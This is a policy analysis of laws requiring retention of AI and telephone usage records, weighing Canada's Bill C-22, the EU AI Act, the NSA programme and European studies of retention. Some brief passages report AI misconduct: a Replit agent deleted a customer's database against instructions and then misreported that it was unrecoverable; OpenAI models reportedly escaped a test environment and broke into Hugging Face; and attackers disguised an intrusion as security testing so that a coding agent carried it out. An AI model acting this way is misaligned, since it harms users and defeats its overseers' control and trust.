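Khoo, Robertson and Israel (2026) make the most detailed legal criticism in *(Un)forced Errors*, a submission to the House committee published by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They call the retention power "almost certainly unconstitutional" because it would cover people with no link to any wrongdoing and leaves metadata undefined. They wrote before the House cut the period to six months and added the "essential" test, but neither change answers the first objection. They also dispute the claim that Canada is catching up with its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The United States and New Zealand do have laws on access to communications,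 as supporters say, but those laws require phone and internet companies to make wiretapping possible, and neither country has mandatory retention.

Companies have raised concerns about the security of the stored data. Google told senators that records on millions of Canadians would create "attractive new attack surfaces for bad actors". Windscribe, a Canadian VPN company, said it would have to leave the country if the bill passed unchanged. Signal and DuckDuckGo were also considering leaving, according to Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill* (2026). Threats to leave are easy to make, and a company could carry one out only partly, as some VPN firms did in India.

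In *Bill C-22*, an October speech to the Senate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo argued that the government had not shown that the benefits of new access systems justified the risk of someone, or something, breaking into them. He cited OpenAI's disclosure in July that experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The Senate's amendments and the government's reply

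The Senate committee approved 11 of 19 proposed amendments. The government supported eight of them. The other three passed over the sponsor's objection:

- Obligations on companies must be necessary and proportionate.
- The definition of "systemic vulnerability", a security weakness that no company has to introduce, no longer depends on international technical standards, and it also covers the risk that somebody alters data.
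- The government must report each year on the use of orders for subscriber information.

The committee adopted the proportionality test by 10 votes to 2. Canada's Privacy Commissioner had recommended such a test. The Intelligence Commissioner had suggested that senators consider requiring the minister to address proportionality directly, because the commissioner's review covers only the reasons the minister gives. When a senator asked four police representatives whether they would accept the test, each answered "no", as Geist (2026) recounts in *No Compromise*. Police witnesses also said they would prefer a one-year retention period.

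On 4 December, the day after the Senate vote, Anandasangaree gave notice of the government's response, which Geist (2026) describes in *Removing the Guardrails*. The government accepts the eight amendments it had supported and rejects the annual report and the new definition of systemic vulnerability. It would keep a version of the proportionality test for ministerial orders but remove it for regulations, which cabinet would use to impose retention on core providers.

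The government gives two reasons. The Senate's wording would require a separate analysis of every obligation in a regulation, which the government thinks would make it harder to balance the factors as a whole. It also says cabinet must already consider necessity and proportionality when it makes regulations. Geist takes this to mean the Cabinet Directive on Regulation, which is a government policy, not a statute. He also notes that when officials opposed Deacon's limit on new data, they reassured senators by pointing to the proportionality test that the government now wants to remove.

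The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. The House's "essential" test already requires cabinet to justify each category of metadata and all its elements. The Senate added a separate requirement that the intrusion be proportionate to the benefit. Cell tower signals may well be essential to some investigations, yet keeping them for everyone may still fail that test. Cabinet must consider privacy under the bill, but without the Senate's test it could find the intrusion excessive and go ahead anyway.

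The change could give users of AI services slightly better protection than phone customers until cabinet added those services to the list of core providers. AI companies are unlikely to be core providers soon, so they are more likely to come under the bill through an order, and orders would keep the test.

No AI company has any duty under the bill yet. The House still has to vote on the government's response to the Senate's amendments, and the Senate then has to accept that response or insist on its amendments. Even after the bill becomes law, cabinet must bring its second part into force and write the regulations.

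The bill also doesn't require AI companies to report users to the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for that requirement after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Anandasangaree said it was a separate issue, and ministers have suggested that another law might deal with it.

### Logs of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logs for a different purpose, which is to show how an AI system behaved so that its maker and the authorities can find faults. The duty covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness, grade exams, help run border controls or act as safety components in certain products. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it.

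Article 12 requires makers to design the system to automatically record, throughout its lifetime, events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after sale and check how it operates. Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

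If an employer uses a high-risk system to rank 300 applicants, a useful log would show when the system ran, which version was used, which applications it processed, what scores it gave and whether a recruiter overrode any of them. The log would mainly contain information about the applicants, who may never have used the system, whereas telephone records and chatbot logs mainly contain information about the user.

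For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields that logs must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Those logs must at least show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. The input may be a photograph of somebody's face, so EU law requires companies to keep content in this case, which the 2006 telecom directive forbade.

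Unlike the telecom directive, the AI Act sets no maximum retention period. It leaves the upper limit to the General Data Protection Regulation, under which a company may keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. A regulator trying to stop an employer from keeping applicants' scores for ten years would have to rely on that general rule.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, delayed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

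### Real names and logs in China

Chinese rules already require public AI services to carry out identity checks, log-keeping and reporting. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep logs of network operation and security incidents for at least six months. The term "network operator" covers practically any company that runs an online service.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover technology that generates text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or an identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish information. Chinese phone companies register each number to a named person, so a user who signs up with a mobile number has in effect given a name. Providers must also check what users enter and what the system produces, and keep the related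 network logs.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information or to unlawfully keep inputs and usage records that could identify a user. But a provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activity must restrict or suspend that person's service, keep the records and report to the authorities. This duty covers much more than crimes such as fraud, because Chinese law also forbids a good deal of political speech.

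A Chinese labelling rule that took effect in September 2025 requires providers to record one kind of AI use. Providers must normally put a visible label on AI-generated content. If a user asks for an unlabelled version, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's own duty to label, but must keep logs for at least six months showing who received it. This is much narrower than logging everyone's chats, because the rule requires a named record only for the use that creates a particular risk. However, under China's real-name system, providers also know who their other users are.

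### India's rules for cloud and VPN companies

In April 2022 India's computer emergency response agency, CERT-In, issued directions to help it investigate cyberattacks. Service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies must keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days and supply them to CERT-In when it asks. The directions don't mention AI, but they cover the systems of a company that runs an AI service in India. They don't say what a record of AI use should contain, so one company might keep only server and firewall logs while another also keeps the time of every user's request.

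Data centres and companies that sell cloud services, virtual servers or VPNs have a heavier duty. They must keep a customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the IP addresses the customer used, the dates of hire and the stated purpose for at least five years after the customer leaves. This rule covers someone who rents AI chips from a cloud company, but usually not someone who types into a chatbot. The stated purpose is easy to falsify, since a customer planning to train a model for fraud can write "research".

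Several consumer VPN companies, including ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN, removed their servers from India in 2022 to avoid collecting these data. Some kept offering Indian IP addresses from servers abroad. AI companies could also serve India from abroad, because a model hosted in Singapore works almost as well for a user in Delhi. A national logging rule therefore needs to cover companies that serve the country from outside, as Canada's definition does, and regulators need a way to enforce the rule against them.

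### What AI companies keep without a mandate

Where no law sets a retention period, companies choose their own, and the periods for consumer chats vary widely. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations in a user's history until the user deletes them, then normally removes them within 30 days. Since Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, it can keep chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them. Otherwise, it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In 2025, Google's Gemini app deleted activity after 18 months by default, and users could choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. With activity saving off, Google still kept chats for up to 72 hours. It could keep chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account.

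Retention periods are shorter for business customers. In 2025 Google kept prompts and replies from its Gemini developer interface for 55 days to detect abuse, while OpenAI's usual period was 30 days.

These periods apply mainly to content. In their privacy policies, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly say they keep IP addresses, device data and times of use for as long as they need them, which could be shorter or longer than the six months in Canada's bill. A mandate would give outsiders a known retention period for metadata, which they now lack, and stop companies from choosing a shorter one.

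The companies check identity selectively. Anthropic asks for a phone number at sign-up, and in 2026 it began to ask some users for a government identity document. OpenAI lets people use a basic version of ChatGPT without an account, but since 2025 an organisation that wants certain advanced models through its API has needed someone to provide a government identity document. OpenAI and Google also estimate users' ages, and an adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake with an identity document or a selfie. These checks leave most ordinary users linked only to an email address, a phone number or a payment card.

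### The United States

No U.S. federal law requires AI companies to log each person who uses their models. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law requires logs of individual users. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed for foreign cloud customers would not have covered people who only chat with a model.

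Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to keep minors away from AI companions. The bill would make chatbot companies require an account and verify every user's age. Companies could keep the age data only as long as they needed it, and they would not have to log what users did or when. Still, the bill would end anonymous use of the chatbots it covers, and ordinary usage logs could become easier to trace to a person once they were tied to age-verified accounts.

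## Stating the purpose and testing whether records serve it

Canada's Bill C-22 would require records to help police and intelligence agencies, the EU AI Act requires logs to expose faults in AI systems, and India's directions are meant to help an agency investigate cyberattacks. A rule has to state its purpose first. People need to know who will use the records, and for what, to judge whether six months is too long, whether an IP address is enough, or whether the rule has failed.

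The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive* (2011) gives the directive's purpose as the investigation, detection and prosecution of serious crime. But each country decided for itself which crimes were serious, and investigating a crime is different from detecting one. Companies across Europe had been storing the data for years by the time of this evaluation, five years after the directive passed. The Commission now wanted to limit the purpose, define serious crime and find a workable way for countries to supply statistics, according to *European Commission presents evaluation report on telecommunications data retention*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

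### Four uses for AI records

Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's files, and police seize a server and find the API key that someone used to have an AI model write the malware. To find out who held the key, the police need one account's details, including its IP addresses and times of use, and the AI company must still have them when the request arrives. The test of such records is how many requests the company can answer and how many of those answers lead to a person.

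Suppose the police have no key and no account, only a hunch that people planning such attacks use AI services in a recognisable way. To act on it, they would have to search everybody's records for the pattern. The test is to compare the number of real suspects the search finds that ordinary requests would have missed with the number of innocent people it flags. When offenders are rare, the large majority of the people flagged will be innocent.

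Detecting misuse is mostly the AI company's own work. The company wants to catch someone writing malware while the requests are still coming in, so it needs to keep prompts or classifier flags for days or weeks. It can block the account without knowing the user's name.

The fourth use is to reconstruct an accident. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin needed a log that showed the instructions and the agent's commands in order, without relying on the agent's own account, but he didn't need it to identify a suspect.

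A log of accounts, IP addresses and times would help the hospital's investigators but do almost nothing for Lemkin. Lemkin would benefit instead from a record of tool calls without customer names, which would be almost useless to the investigators. Legislators who ask for "AI logs" without specifying which fields they need will probably get the ones that are cheapest to keep.

Telecom experience covers only the first two uses, identifying suspects and searching for unknown ones. Lawmakers didn't write retention mandates to help phone companies spot misuse of the telephone, and a phone network doesn't act on its own, so the evidence below can't settle whether logs help with misuse or accidents.

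### The NSA's search of everyone's calls

The most closely examined attempt to find unknown suspects in phone records is the bulk programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). It began on the president's authority after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and from May 2006 it ran under secret court orders that relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Certain phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records every day, without names or content, and the NSA kept them for five years. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to the press.

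*Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) describes how a search worked. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a phone number was associated with terrorism. An analyst could then see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with those. The NSA called each step a hop. If each phone has been in contact with 100 others, three hops reach up to a million phones.

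In the Section 215 telephone records program, the government held the data itself, so this was not a retention mandate. The program still shows what searching everybody's records achieves, because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body with access to classified files, checked the results case by case. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) first grants that bulk collection had advantages in principle. It was faster than asking each phone company for records. It reached back five years, much further than companies had to keep toll records. It could also reveal links that no one would have thought to look for. For example, if suspect A calls an unknown number B, and B calls a known terrorist C, an analyst with only A's records sees nothing odd about B.

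These advantages had not necessarily made a difference. Intelligence officials had listed 54 successes to which this programme, or a separate one that collected the content of foreigners' messages, had contributed. Only 12 involved the phone records. The board sorted those 12 by what the records had done, placing some under more than one heading.

| What the phone records did | Cases, out of 12 |
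|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to disrupting a plot | 0 |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The board found that the NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and that the FBI used ordinary surveillance to follow the main plotter, Najibullah Zazi. The phone records supplied one previously unknown number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

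The single unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it was tracking. The FBI reopened an old investigation of him, and a jury convicted him and three others of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. None of them had planned an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number already appeared in other open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court found that the classified record in his case didn't support officials' public statements about the programme's role.

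The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. Nearly all the useful information the programme produced duplicated what the FBI had obtained by other means.

Defenders of the programme argued that it could have prevented the 2001 attacks. In early 2000 one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, made calls from San Diego to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where they came from. The board replied that the NSA already had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies which of their customers had been in contact with it. The government could have done this without collecting everybody's records, provided the phone companies had kept them.

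The five members agreed on ten of their twelve recommendations, including cutting storage from five years to three and searches from three hops to two. They split three to two in favour of ending the programme. Rachel Brand, who dissented, argued against judging the records by whether they had already stopped an attack, and said their main benefit was being immediately available if another large plot appeared. Elisebeth Collins Cook, the other dissenter, thought the majority undervalued how much the records helped in ranking leads and ruling people out, though she agreed that the government had failed to justify the programme as it then stood.

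Brand's argument deserves some weight, because seven years with few large plots is a short trial for a tool meant for rare disasters. Advocates of AI logging often have rare disasters in mind too, such as a user who gets help with a biological weapon. The majority answered that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks in its lifetime, on the subway, an airliner and Times Square. An AI company can also run drills. Its testers could open accounts under false names and imitate an attacker to see whether investigators could find them in the retained records. If the investigators regularly failed, the case for keeping the records as insurance would be weak.

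The board also declined to recommend that phone companies keep records for the government's benefit. Brand was sceptical of that idea because people would want the data for many purposes besides national security once companies had to hold it, a concern that applies to every mandate.

### The narrower programme of 2015 to 2019

Phone companies kept the records under the narrower programme that replaced bulk collection in 2015. If a court approved a particular number, the NSA could receive the call records of that number, its contacts and their contacts. The NSA still received about 434 million records in 2018, including duplicates, from orders for only 11 targets.

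The same oversight board reviewed the new programme in 2020. From 2015 to 2019 the programme cost about 100 million dollars and produced 15 intelligence reports, or nearly 7 million dollars a report. The FBI already had the information in 13 of them. The other two contained new information. One led the FBI to check a person and take no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation.

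The data was also unreliable. In 2018 the NSA found that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive. It couldn't separate these from the rest, so it deleted every record it had collected under the programme since 2015. The agency stopped using the programme in early 2019, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in 2020.

The narrower collection addressed much of the privacy complaint, but it was not much more useful than the old one, because the FBI could still get most of the same records with a targeted request. Anyone who proposes a special system for searching AI usage records should first find out which records investigators can't get from the AI company with a subpoena or warrant.

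### Clear-up rates in Germany

Most retention laws serve ordinary policing, so the test is whether police solve more crimes when companies keep data. Germany offered an unusual opportunity to test this because companies there began retaining traffic data in 2008 and the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law in March 2010. The justice ministry then had the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law study what police had lost.

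*Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, 2012) describes how the researchers combined several weaker methods because no controlled experiment was possible. They interviewed investigators, prosecutors and judges, examined earlier data on requests, asked phone companies what they deleted, looked into individual cases, and compared Germany with Austria and Switzerland. They also tracked clear-up rates (the share of recorded crimes for which police identify a suspect) from 1987 to 2010.

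The clear-up rates showed no change that the researchers could link to retention, even for crimes where police said they needed the data most. Switzerland had required retention for about ten years, but its rates were not systematically higher than Germany's.

This result is weak evidence against retention, though opponents have cited it ever since. Albrecht himself says that only a drastic fall in clear-up rates would have been visible. Germany recorded about six million crimes in 2010. If retained data had solved 5,000 more of them, the national clear-up rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The period of retention was also a poor test of its effects. According to an English translation of the study's conclusions (Max Planck Institute, 2022), temporary court orders blocked nearly all access to the retained data in internet crime cases even while the law was in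 force.

The researchers had originally planned a better test, which was to read the files of cases that prosecutors had dropped because they couldn't get the data. The Max Planck Institute's press release *Schutzlücken durch den Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung?* (2012) explains that the states' justice departments couldn't provide the necessary help in time, so the file review was partly replaced by the analysis of clear-up rates. The institute wrote the release to rebut a suggestion in *Der Spiegel* that it had written its report to please the ministry.

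The researchers checked some killings that the federal police had listed as examples of cases harmed by missing data. Of the five committed in Germany, three had led to convictions for murder or manslaughter within a year. In the fourth, investigators had the retained data from the start, and it could not have taken them further. The researchers couldn't trace what happened in the fifth. These cases don't show that missing data never matters in a murder investigation, but they do show that an official list of examples is weak evidence until someone has read the case files.

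In the interviews, however, investigators in every field regarded past traffic data as indispensable and thought preservation orders were no adequate substitute. They said the most serious gap was in IP addresses, and one compared the internet to road traffic without number plates. Police also said that in at least two cases they had failed to avert a threat to somebody's life because companies refused their requests for traffic data.

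Investigators had also changed how they worked. Some asked for data sooner and more often, before they had narrowed down their suspects, because they feared that companies would delete it. Some turned to wiretaps, which intrude more on the suspect because they capture content. Others didn't ask because they assumed the data was already gone. Official statistics on refused requests exclude requests that were never made, so they understate how much deletion hinders investigations.

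Clear-up statistics can also mislead in the other direction. *Germany*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, called retention superfluous because German police cleared up 71% of internet offences without it in 2010, compared with 55% of other offences. But much recorded internet crime is fraud by sellers or buyers who leave behind a bank account or delivery address. A high clear-up rate for such fraud is little evidence of how often police solve cases where an IP address is the only lead.

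### Crime rates across Europe

Comparing many countries should reveal smaller effects, provided their statistics are comparable. *General data retention effects on crime* (2020), from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), gathered clear-up rates from EU countries and could not establish any direct correlation between those rates and having a retention law. It cautioned against using its figures to compare countries.

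*Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) tests whether retention prevents crime, using data on 147 regions in 12 European countries from 2000 to 2019. Countries introduced retention in different years, so the study can compare regions that had it with regions that didn't yet. If crime falls in a region after retention begins, but not in regions still without it, retention is a possible cause. The study also adjusts for income, unemployment, education, age and population density.

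The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026) found that property crime (defined to include fraud) had fallen by 7 to 8 percent two years after countries introduced retention. Violent crime did not change significantly. Clear-up rates rose only slightly, so Maennig attributes most of the fall to deterrence and warns that the effect may fade as offenders adapt.

This is the best statistical evidence in favour of retention, but it depends on the choice of method. The usual model, which the 2023 paper also reports, shows property crime nearly 5% higher a year after retention began. Maennig and Wilhelm have good reason to distrust that figure, because the usual model can treat regions that already have retention as if they did not, and can even get the direction of an effect wrong. They rely on a newer method that compares only with regions still without retention.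 But the 147 regions share only about a dozen national laws, which leaves few independent cases, and many of those laws took effect around the 2008 financial crisis. It is also odd that a law that barely raised thieves' chance of being caught would deter so many of them.

If deterrence is the main benefit of keeping records, users have to know that records are kept. A secret order to an AI company, such as Bill C-22 would allow, can't deter users because they won't know about it.

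### Requests, casework and official reviews

The European Commission's 2011 evaluation was much more favourable to retention than the Max Planck study. *Data retention directive*, the Commission's later summary, says that retention had proven useful in criminal investigations. Part of the evidence was the volume of requests, which averaged 148,000 a year in data from 20 countries. Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner responsible, argued that police wouldn't spend money and staff on data that didn't help.

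*European Commission top 10 misleading statements on data retention* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, points out that Poland alone made half of those requests. Without Poland, the average falls to about 78,000. Either figure shows that police wanted the data, but not what they achieved with it. Police may send requests because the data is cheap and requesting it is standard procedure.

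The Commission had little other data to count. Albrecht notes that only a third of member states contributed to the evaluation, and that their figures didn't separate retained data from ordinary business records, minor crimes from serious ones, or successful requests from useless ones. This was partly because the directive required countries to report how many requests companies answered, how old the data was and how many requests failed, but not what happened in the investigations. A government could therefore comply fully without learning whether retention worked.

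Casework gives a more convincing reason to keep one kind of record. In July 2014 Theresa May, then Britain's home secretary, told Parliament about a Europol investigation of online child sexual exploitation. Of 371 suspects in the UK, where companies retained data, police could investigate 240, and 121 arrests or convictions followed. Of 377 suspects in Germany, which had no data retention, police could investigate seven and arrested nobody. May was arguing for a new retention law, and the two countries differ in more than their telecom rules. Still, it is hard to explain why police could investigate 65% of suspects in the UK and only 2% in Germany without the deleted records.

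This result is compatible with the flat clear-up rates, because a few hundred such cases are too few to noticeably change a rate based on six million crimes. The cases also concern only the first of the four uses, since police already had an IP address for each suspect and needed a name. The German police figures behind the current bill also have the strength of starting from a known set of cases. However, tracing a connection does not necessarily lead to a conviction, and neither set of figures shows that anyone needed records of who telephoned whom.

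The main official finding that conflicts with the American board's comes from Britain's Bulk Powers Review of 2016. David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed terrorism laws for the government, and a small security-cleared team examined several powers, including the intelligence agencies' power to collect phone metadata in bulk. They studied about 60 cases, questioned intelligence officers and read internal documents. Anderson concluded that bulk metadata had contributed significantly to disrupting terrorist operations, and that the agencies couldn't have matched its results with targeted requests. He also found that the alternatives, where they existed, often intruded more on privacy.

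Two careful reviews of similar data thus reached opposite conclusions, partly because the agencies used the data very differently. The NSA searched on fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, while MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its data in 2015. MI5 routinely used its database to find out whom a suspect was in touch with, whereas the NSA's database mostly duplicated what the FBI got elsewhere. The British data also covered only the past 12 months, so whatever value it had didn't depend on five years of storage.

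The reviewers also had different questions to answer. The American board asked whether the results justified the intrusion on nearly every citizen. Anderson's terms of reference limited him to judging whether the agencies had an operational need, and left proportionality to Parliament. The agencies supplied his cases, as American officials had supplied the list of 54. He could test each case, but he had no random sample of searches, so his review can't show how often a search produced nothing useful.

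### What AI misuse reports show

AI companies publish accounts of misuse they have found and stopped, and these are the closest equivalent to case files for AI usage records. These accounts mostly concern detection, for which telecom is of little use as a precedent.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, while it banned accounts and warned victims. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work and at its peak made several requests a second. Metadata would show that speed, but the attackers had split the operation into innocent-looking tasks and posed as security testers, so nobody could have recognised the attack without seeing the content.

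Detection can also come late. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used the same agent to steal data and extort money, targeting at least 17 organisations.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through some 16 million exchanges. It said it had connected the accounts through metadata (IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing) and had traced some of them to particular researchers. None of the accounts need have looked suspicious on its own. This is the clearest published example of AI usage records showing who is working with whom, as call records do.

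Police have begun to ask for AI records too. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported on what it called the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent was investigating the administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts. Investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had typed them. OpenAI could search for the prompts only because it had kept the content of users' chats. A log of times and token counts would have helped only if the agent also knew when the suspect had sent the prompts. Investigators identified him by other means, so the records helped more to confirm a suspect than to find one, much as in most of the board's twelve cases.

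Sometimes the records exist but don't help. In June 2025, about eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI banned the future attacker's account because its systems and staff had flagged descriptions of gun violence. Employees considered telling the police but decided that the case didn't meet the company's threshold of an imminent and credible threat. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting. Keeping records for longer would not have changed this, because the failures were in deciding whether to report the case and in recognising a returning user.

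In the misuse cases that companies have published, the logs they chose to keep were usually enough. This is almost inevitable, because a company can't report misuse it has no records of. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but no one knows how many it missed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well its logs work. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and publishing them makes the companies look vigilant.

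One sign that voluntary logs fell short is that Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models in 2026, in effect conceding that the policy hid some attacks from it. Anthropic fixed the problem without a law, but nothing obliges its competitors to do the same. No AI company's logs will record someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

These reports make a fair case for keeping content and flags briefly so that companies can detect misuse. They offer almost no evidence for keeping everyone's metadata for six months or a year so that police can identify suspects later. The missing figure is the number of police requests that AI companies couldn't answer because they had already deleted the data, broken down by the type of record and the age of the events. A government could require AI companies to count those failures for a year before deciding whether to make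 them keep any records longer.

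## Choosing what to record and working out what it reveals

Once drafters have settled a rule's purpose, they have to list the fields to record for it. Each field should answer a question that investigators will ask, but it will also reveal something about the far larger number of users who are not under investigation.

| Field | What it adds to an investigation | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Connect a use of the service to a person or payer | Who uses AI, and which services they pay for |
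| IP address and port number | Lead to an internet connection when the account details are false | Rough location and, over time, home, workplace and travel |
| Time of each request | Matches a request to an event; needed to trace a shared IP address | Working hours, sleep and changes in routine |
| Device identifier | Links a banned user's new account to the old one | Which accounts belong to one person or household |
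| Model and app name | Show what the system could do | The subject, if the app has only one use |
| Token counts | Show the scale of use | Roughly what kind of task it was |
| Conversation identifier | Puts related requests in order | How long the user stayed with one matter |
| Tools called | Show what an agent did | Which outside services the user relied on |
| Topic label | Lets investigators search for a subject without having a suspect | The subject of every chat |
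| Safety flag or score | Points reviewers to chats that may break the rules | That a classifier suspected the user, rightly or wrongly |

The table shows what each field reveals on its own, so it understates how much the records reveal together. Records pile up over months, and anyone who holds them can match them against other data. Researchers have measured how much more telephone records reveal when they are combined in these ways.

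### What volunteers' phone records revealed

In late 2013, American officials were defending the NSA's collection of phone records by saying the records were only metadata. Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler of Stanford University began testing how sensitive such records were at that time. They and their colleague John Mitchell published the final results in 2016 as *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata*.

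Volunteers installed an Android app called MetaPhone, which copied the other party's number, the time and the length of each call and text in their phones' history. The app didn't collect what anyone said or wrote. It also took information from the volunteers' Facebook profiles, which the researchers used to check their guesses. More than 800 people supplied records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The records covered roughly six months.

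Officials had stressed that the NSA's records contained no names, so the researchers tested how hard it was to add them. They picked 30,000 numbers at random and used a program to look them up on Yelp, Google Places and Facebook. The program matched 32% of the numbers to a person or business, as Hines reports in *Study Reveals Exactly How Easy It Is for the NSA to Spy*. When the researchers also searched Google by hand and used Intelius, a commercial database, they identified 82% of the numbers they checked, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). A phone company could instead look up the numbers in its own customer files.

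Once a phone number is matched to a name, a call to it can reveal a lot about the caller. *MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2014), an interim report on the study's first 546 participants, found that 57% had at least one call with a health service, 40% with a financial service, 10% with a legal service and 8% with a religious organisation. Many of the medical numbers belonged to specialists. For example, 8% of participants had been in contact with a mental health or family service, and 1% with a substance abuse service.

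Several calls together revealed more than any single one. One participant spoke at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy and made short calls to a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another contacted several neurology practices and a hotline for a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis. A third called a shop specialising in AR semi-automatic rifles and the customer service line of a company that makes them. A fourth had a long early-morning call with her sister, phoned the local Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks.

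The researchers used public sources to confirm the heart condition and the rifle. They decided not to ask the other participants about such private matters, so the inferences about them remain unconfirmed. The examples show what call records can reveal, but not how often such inferences are wrong.

The Facebook profiles gave a better check on two other traits. The researchers guessed that people belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most, which was right for 11 of 15 participants. They also guessed each participant's current city without any location data, by finding where most of the businesses the person called were clustered. This was right for 57%, which is impressive given how many cities there are, but police who relied on it would have the wrong city more than two times in five. Inferences from metadata can be accurate enough to invade someone's privacy but still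 too unreliable to act on.

Nearly all of these results came from the number dialled, which AI usage records lack. Records of AI agents could include something similar. If an agent books an appointment through a clinic's system or sends a form to a law firm, a log that names each outside service is much like a list of numbers dialled, and anyone reading it could identify the clinic or firm without a directory.

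### How many people are within two or three steps

The Stanford researchers also measured how many people an investigator can reach with the NSA's method of following contacts from one number. A common estimate assumes that every phone has the same number of contacts, *d*, so that *h* steps reach about *d*<sup>*h*</sup> phones.

In real networks, friends have many contacts in common, which makes the true figure lower than this formula gives, and some numbers are in contact with millions of people, which can make it vastly higher. In another interim report, also called *MetaPhone*, Mayer and Mutchler found that only one pair of participants had ever phoned each other, yet more than 90% of participants were connected through numbers outside the study. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5% of the participants, so each of them was two steps from everyone else in that group. Skype's shared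 outgoing numbers and telephone spammers had the same effect. On average, more than 10% of participants were within two steps of any one participant, and a simulation consistently put a majority within three.

If these results hold for the whole country, analysts had legal authority to see the records of most Americans until 2013, because they could take three steps through five years of records. Later rules allowed two steps and 18 months. The researchers estimated that one starting number would then give access to the records of about 25,000 people, but Chicago Policy Review notes that this figure leaves out the national hub numbers. Mutchler told Hines that limits on steps are "mostly useless" unless someone removes the hubs first. The estimates describe what the law permitted, and the researchers didn't know how many records analysts actually looked at. Court opinions suggested that NSA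 staff could choose to ignore the hubs.

The participants were volunteers who needed an Android phone and a Facebook account, so they didn't represent American phone users. The researchers also had no call records for the people whom participants phoned, so they had to simulate the third step. Mayer told PBS that the underlying causes "weren't sample-specific". He is probably right about the hubs, since a voicemail number connects everyone who uses it, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

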